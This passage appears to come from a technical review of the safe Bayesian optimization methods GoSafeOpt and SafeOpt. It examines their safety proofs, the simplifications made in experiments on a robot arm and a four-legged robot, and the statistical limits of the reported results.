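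None of these papers proves that either repair works for global exploration. LoSBO and the algorithm of Tokmak and colleagues run only parameters already in the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues expect their approach to work for most variants of SafeOpt, but leave this to future work. Tokmak and colleagues say their norm estimate applies equally to GoSafeOpt, but they don't give a separate proof.

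It may not be hard to prove that a repaired GoSafeOpt is safe. The existing proof for the global stage uses the statistical model only to obtain lower bounds for the backups, and a measured value minus E would also be a valid lower bound. The engineer would still have to supply L_x and Ξ. Proving that the repaired algorithm finds the optimum looks harder if the repair uses LoSBO, because LoSBO has no such proof even within a single safe region.

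## What the experiments found

The version of GoSafeOpt that Sukhija and colleagues ran on robots differs from the algorithm in the proofs. It uses a fixed confidence multiplier, limits the length of each stage, simplifies the boundary condition and discards some of the data. They tested it on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, first in the physics simulator MuJoCo and then on the real arm. Two members of the team later helped apply GoSafeOpt to a four-legged robot.

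### The simplified version

In the full algorithm, the global stage begins only when the local stage has finished. The simplified version switches to the global stage after a set number of local trials, and returns to local trials once it finds a new safe setting or reaches a second limit. If the global stage finds no new safe setting, the next local stage is shorter.

The table gives the settings for the three arm tasks. A search is one complete run of the algorithm from its initial safe settings.

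| Task | State variables | Tuned parameters | Searches | Trials per search | Local limit | Global limit | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target (simulated) | 6 | 2 | 20 | 200 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Following a path (simulated) | 7 | 4 | 20 | 200 | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| Following a path beside a wall (real) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 3 |

All three tasks allow more local trials than global ones. This fits the results on the toy problem, where the search ended at a poor optimum when it had too few local trials. Sukhija and colleagues ran the toy problem 20 times for each split between local and global trials. None of the experiments in these runs were unsafe, even though the toy system had random disturbances and the proofs apply only to systems without them. But the disturbances were small, typically about 0.01, while the state could safely range from −0.9 to 0.9.

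The simplified boundary condition uses only two sets of stored states, interior states with large lower bounds and marginal states with smaller ones. A risky rollout may continue while the robot is within a distance d_u of an interior state or within a shorter distance d_l of a marginal one. In the reaching task, interior states had lower bounds of at least 0.6, and marginal states had lower bounds between 0.4 and 0.6.

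Sukhija and colleagues state that their changes give up the guarantee of finding the optimum but do not affect safety. For the boundary condition, this is true only if the two distances are short enough. By the reasoning in the safety proof, each must satisfy

d ≤ η / L_x − Ξ

where η is the smallest lower bound in the set. With the values from the earlier example, L_x = 2 and Ξ = 0.02, d_u could be at most 0.28 and d_l at most 0.18. In the experiments, however, Sukhija and colleagues chose the distances from the kernel, by setting a minimum correlation between the present state and the stored one. The published settings list a minimum of 0.94 for interior states and 0.90 for marginal ones. Correlation falls with distance, so these values would make d_u the shorter distance, contrary to the definition. This may be a misprint, but it means that the published settings do not establish how cautious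 the rule was.

The experiments also used more information from each rollout than the proofs assume. On the arm, Sukhija and colleagues could measure the margin remaining from each state onward, so they fitted a Gaussian process to parameters and states together. Each stored state could then have its own lower bound instead of one shared across the whole rollout.

Each rollout adds 50 to 100 data points, and the calculations slow down as these accumulate. Once there were more than 1,000 points, the algorithm kept a random sample of 500, favouring points with lower bounds near zero. A state may therefore lose its nearby backup, which cannot happen in the full algorithm.

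### Reaching a target in simulation

In the first task, the arm had to move its hand to a target as fast as possible, with penalties for high speeds and strong motor commands. Its controller acted like a spring and damper connecting the hand to the target. A standard method, the linear-quadratic regulator, calculated the controller's gains from two weights, one favouring accuracy and the other gentle commands. The calculation relied on an inaccurate model of the arm, so GoSafeOpt tuned the two weights to compensate. Sukhija and colleagues also used the model to reject in advance any weights predicted to make the arm respond too slowly.

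The safety constraint limits overshoot, apparently by requiring that the hand never be more than 8% farther from the target than it was at the start. The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would make the starting state unsafe. The formula for the toy problem also has the opposite sign.

A simulated arm cannot break, so Sukhija and colleagues could also test a grid of weights and map which were safe. They found a safe region separate from the one where the search began. SafeOpt did not reach that region in 200 trials and barely improved on its initial settings. GoSafeOpt reached it and achieved a final score within 0.007 of the best on the grid, well inside the chosen tolerance of 0.1.

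This is the most direct evidence that the global stage can cross an unsafe gap, because the map shows that the regions were separate. The size of the improvement over SafeOpt depends on where the search began. The best controller in the starting region was hardly better than the initial one, so SafeOpt could improve very little there.

In this task, an average of 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. That is about four unsafe trials out of 4,000 (20 searches of 200 trials each). All of them occurred during local exploration of the second region, where Sukhija and colleagues suspect that the constraint value changes abruptly. They argue that SafeOpt would probably have failed too if it had started in that region.

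This counts in favor of the global stage, but SafeOpt would never have entered the second region from the first. GoSafeOpt goes on to explore regions that the engineer has not checked, using a kernel and multiplier that may not suit them. The four unsafe trials also look more serious when counted by search. If each occurred in a different search, a fifth of the searches included a failure, and one failure may be enough to break a real robot. Sukhija and colleagues note that a larger multiplier could prevent such failures, but this task already used the largest of the three.

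### Following a path in simulation

In the second task, the hand had to follow a curved path as fast as possible without straying more than a fixed distance from it. The state included a seventh variable for progress along the path. GoSafeOpt tuned three weights for the gains and a fourth parameter for the pace. The slowest pace took 500 time steps to complete the path, and the fastest took 100. A faster pace improves the score but makes it harder to stay close to the path.

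Sukhija and colleagues compared GoSafeOpt with SafeOptSwarm and expected improvement with constraints (EIC). SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for larger parameter spaces, searches for the next trial with a swarm of moving candidate points instead of a fixed grid. EIC tends to avoid settings that look unsafe but may still try them.

GoSafeOpt found considerably better controllers than SafeOptSwarm, and neither had an unsafe trial in 20 searches. EIC performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but had more than 15 unsafe trials on average. Avoiding unsafe trials therefore had little effect on GoSafeOpt's performance here, whereas in the pendulum test of GoSafe it required many more experiments.

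The reason GoSafeOpt beat SafeOptSwarm is less clear. Sukhija and colleagues report a map of the safe settings only for the reaching task, so the better controllers may or may not have been in a separate region. When local stages are limited, a global trial can also reach a distant part of the same region before local exploration does.

Twenty searches without a failure are good evidence against frequent failures, but they can't rule out occasional ones. If one search in ten included a failure, 20 searches in a row would still be free of failures about 12% of the time.

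### A real arm beside a wall

On the real arm, the hand had to follow a path close to a wall as accurately as possible. The constraint was the hand's distance from the wall. GoSafeOpt tuned the controller's stiffness in three directions, with each stiffness set as a multiple of the manufacturer's value. The multiples could range from 0 to 1.2, and all three started at 0.6.

The computer received the arm's state 250 times a second but checked the boundary condition only 100 times a second. Ξ therefore had to cover the arm's movement over the 10 milliseconds between checks, not just the 4 milliseconds between measurements.

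All 150 trials with GoSafeOpt were safe, and so were all the trials with SafeOptSwarm. In one global trial, the arm moved toward the wall, and the computer switched to a backup that steered it away.

After 50 trials each, the controller tuned with GoSafeOpt followed the path considerably better than the one tuned with SafeOptSwarm. It also did better than the manufacturer's settings. Two of GoSafeOpt's three multiples ended at 1.2, the top of the allowed range, so stiffer settings might have worked even better. Beating the manufacturer's settings is a modest result, since those presumably have to suit many tasks and not just this path.

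As far as the team knew, the safe settings for the real arm formed one connected region, in which SafeOptSwarm would have found the same optimum with enough trials. The arm experiment therefore didn't demonstrate a jump across an unsafe gap either. GoSafeOpt did better because a global trial reached a better part of the region, so the global trials were worthwhile even in a search of only 50 trials.

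Three searches are too few to establish how safe the method is. If half of all searches included a failure, three in a row without one would still happen one time in eight. The figure of 50 trials per search also excludes the hardware trials that Sukhija and colleagues used to choose the settings.

### No direct comparison with GoSafe

Sukhija and colleagues did not run the original GoSafe on any of the arm tasks, because the arm has too many state variables for GoSafe's grid. They could have compared GoSafe with GoSafeOpt on a smaller system, such as the toy problem, which has only one state variable, or a real pendulum, on which Baumann and colleagues had already run GoSafe. That comparison could show how much GoSafeOpt loses by not actively exploring states.

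Sukhija and colleagues expect this loss to be small, and the reaching task partly supports this. GoSafeOpt came so close to the best result on the grid that GoSafe could hardly have done better. The true optimum is unknown in the other two arm tasks, so GoSafe might have found better controllers there if it had been practical to run.

The 2021 workshop paper does not fill this gap, although its title refers to GoSafe. Sukhija and colleagues reported testing an algorithm of that name on a real robot arm, but it was probably an early form of GoSafeOpt, since they consider the original GoSafe impractical for such a system.

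### A four-legged robot

Sukhija and colleagues suggested legged robots as another use for GoSafeOpt, because tuning is important for making them walk. *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Widmer, Kang and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve motors. Each motor has an angle and a speed, so the state has 24 variables. With ten values per variable, GoSafe's grid would have 10²⁴ points. Bhavya Sukhija and Andreas Krause also co-wrote this paper, so it is not an independent test.

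The robot's controller plans its movements and calculates the motor commands from a model. Friction and other effects in the motors make the joints deviate from the plan, and feedback gains correct the difference. Motors in the same position on each leg share their gains, so there are only six to tune, an angle gain and a speed gain for each of the three motors on a leg.

The best gains depend on the gait, such as a trot or a crawl. Widmer and colleagues therefore added the gait as a context, meaning a condition that the user sets and the algorithm does not change. Five numbers describe it:

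- the fraction of each stride that a foot spends on the ground
- the duration of a stride
- the timing of the other three legs relative to the first (three numbers).

The Gaussian process takes these numbers as extra inputs, so trials with one gait can improve the predictions for another. Each gait still has its own safe set and backups, and the engineer must supply at least one safe setting for each. Widmer and colleagues extended the safety and optimality proofs to this case under similar assumptions.

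A trial counted as safe if the combined error in the joint angles stayed below a limit throughout. This error measures how closely the joints follow the plan, but doesn't directly measure whether the robot falls.

In simulation, Widmer and colleagues added motor disturbances that could make the robot unstable, tuned eight gains, and ran each method ten times. For the trot, GoSafeOpt found better gains faster than SafeOpt and performed nearly as well as GP-UCB, a Bayesian optimization method with no safety constraint. GP-UCB broke the error limit in 4.7% of trot trials and 8% of crawl trials, while the safe methods never did. The team tuned the crawl after the trot. Both SafeOpt and GoSafeOpt did better on the crawl when given the gait as context, probably because they could use the data from the trot, and GoSafeOpt with context found the best gains.

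On the real robot, GoSafeOpt tuned the trot and then the crawl, with 50 trials for each. Widmer and colleagues repeated this three times, and no trial broke the limit. The tuned gains greatly reduced the tracking error and the vibration of the motors. The best gains for the trot worked less well for the crawl than gains tuned for the crawl, which supports tuning each gait separately.

Widmer and colleagues ran no other algorithm on the real robot, so the hardware test compares the robot only before and after tuning. They alternated ten local trials with up to five global ones, which allows about 15 global trials per gait. But they do not report how often a backup took over, or whether any global trial on the robot found a new safe region. The test shows that GoSafeOpt can tune a real robot with 24 state variables, but local exploration alone might have produced the same improvement.

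The rule for switching to a backup also appears to have been looser on the real robot than in simulation. The computer switches when the current state is too far from the stored states, and the published settings imply the maximum distance allowed. For stored states with a large safety margin, this distance is about 2.6 in simulation and 3.9 on the robot. For those with a smaller margin, it is about 1.0 in simulation and 3.3 on the robot. This comparison assumes that both setups scale the state the same way. Widmer and colleagues warn that choosing these settings poorly can make global exploration unsafe or prevent it altogether.
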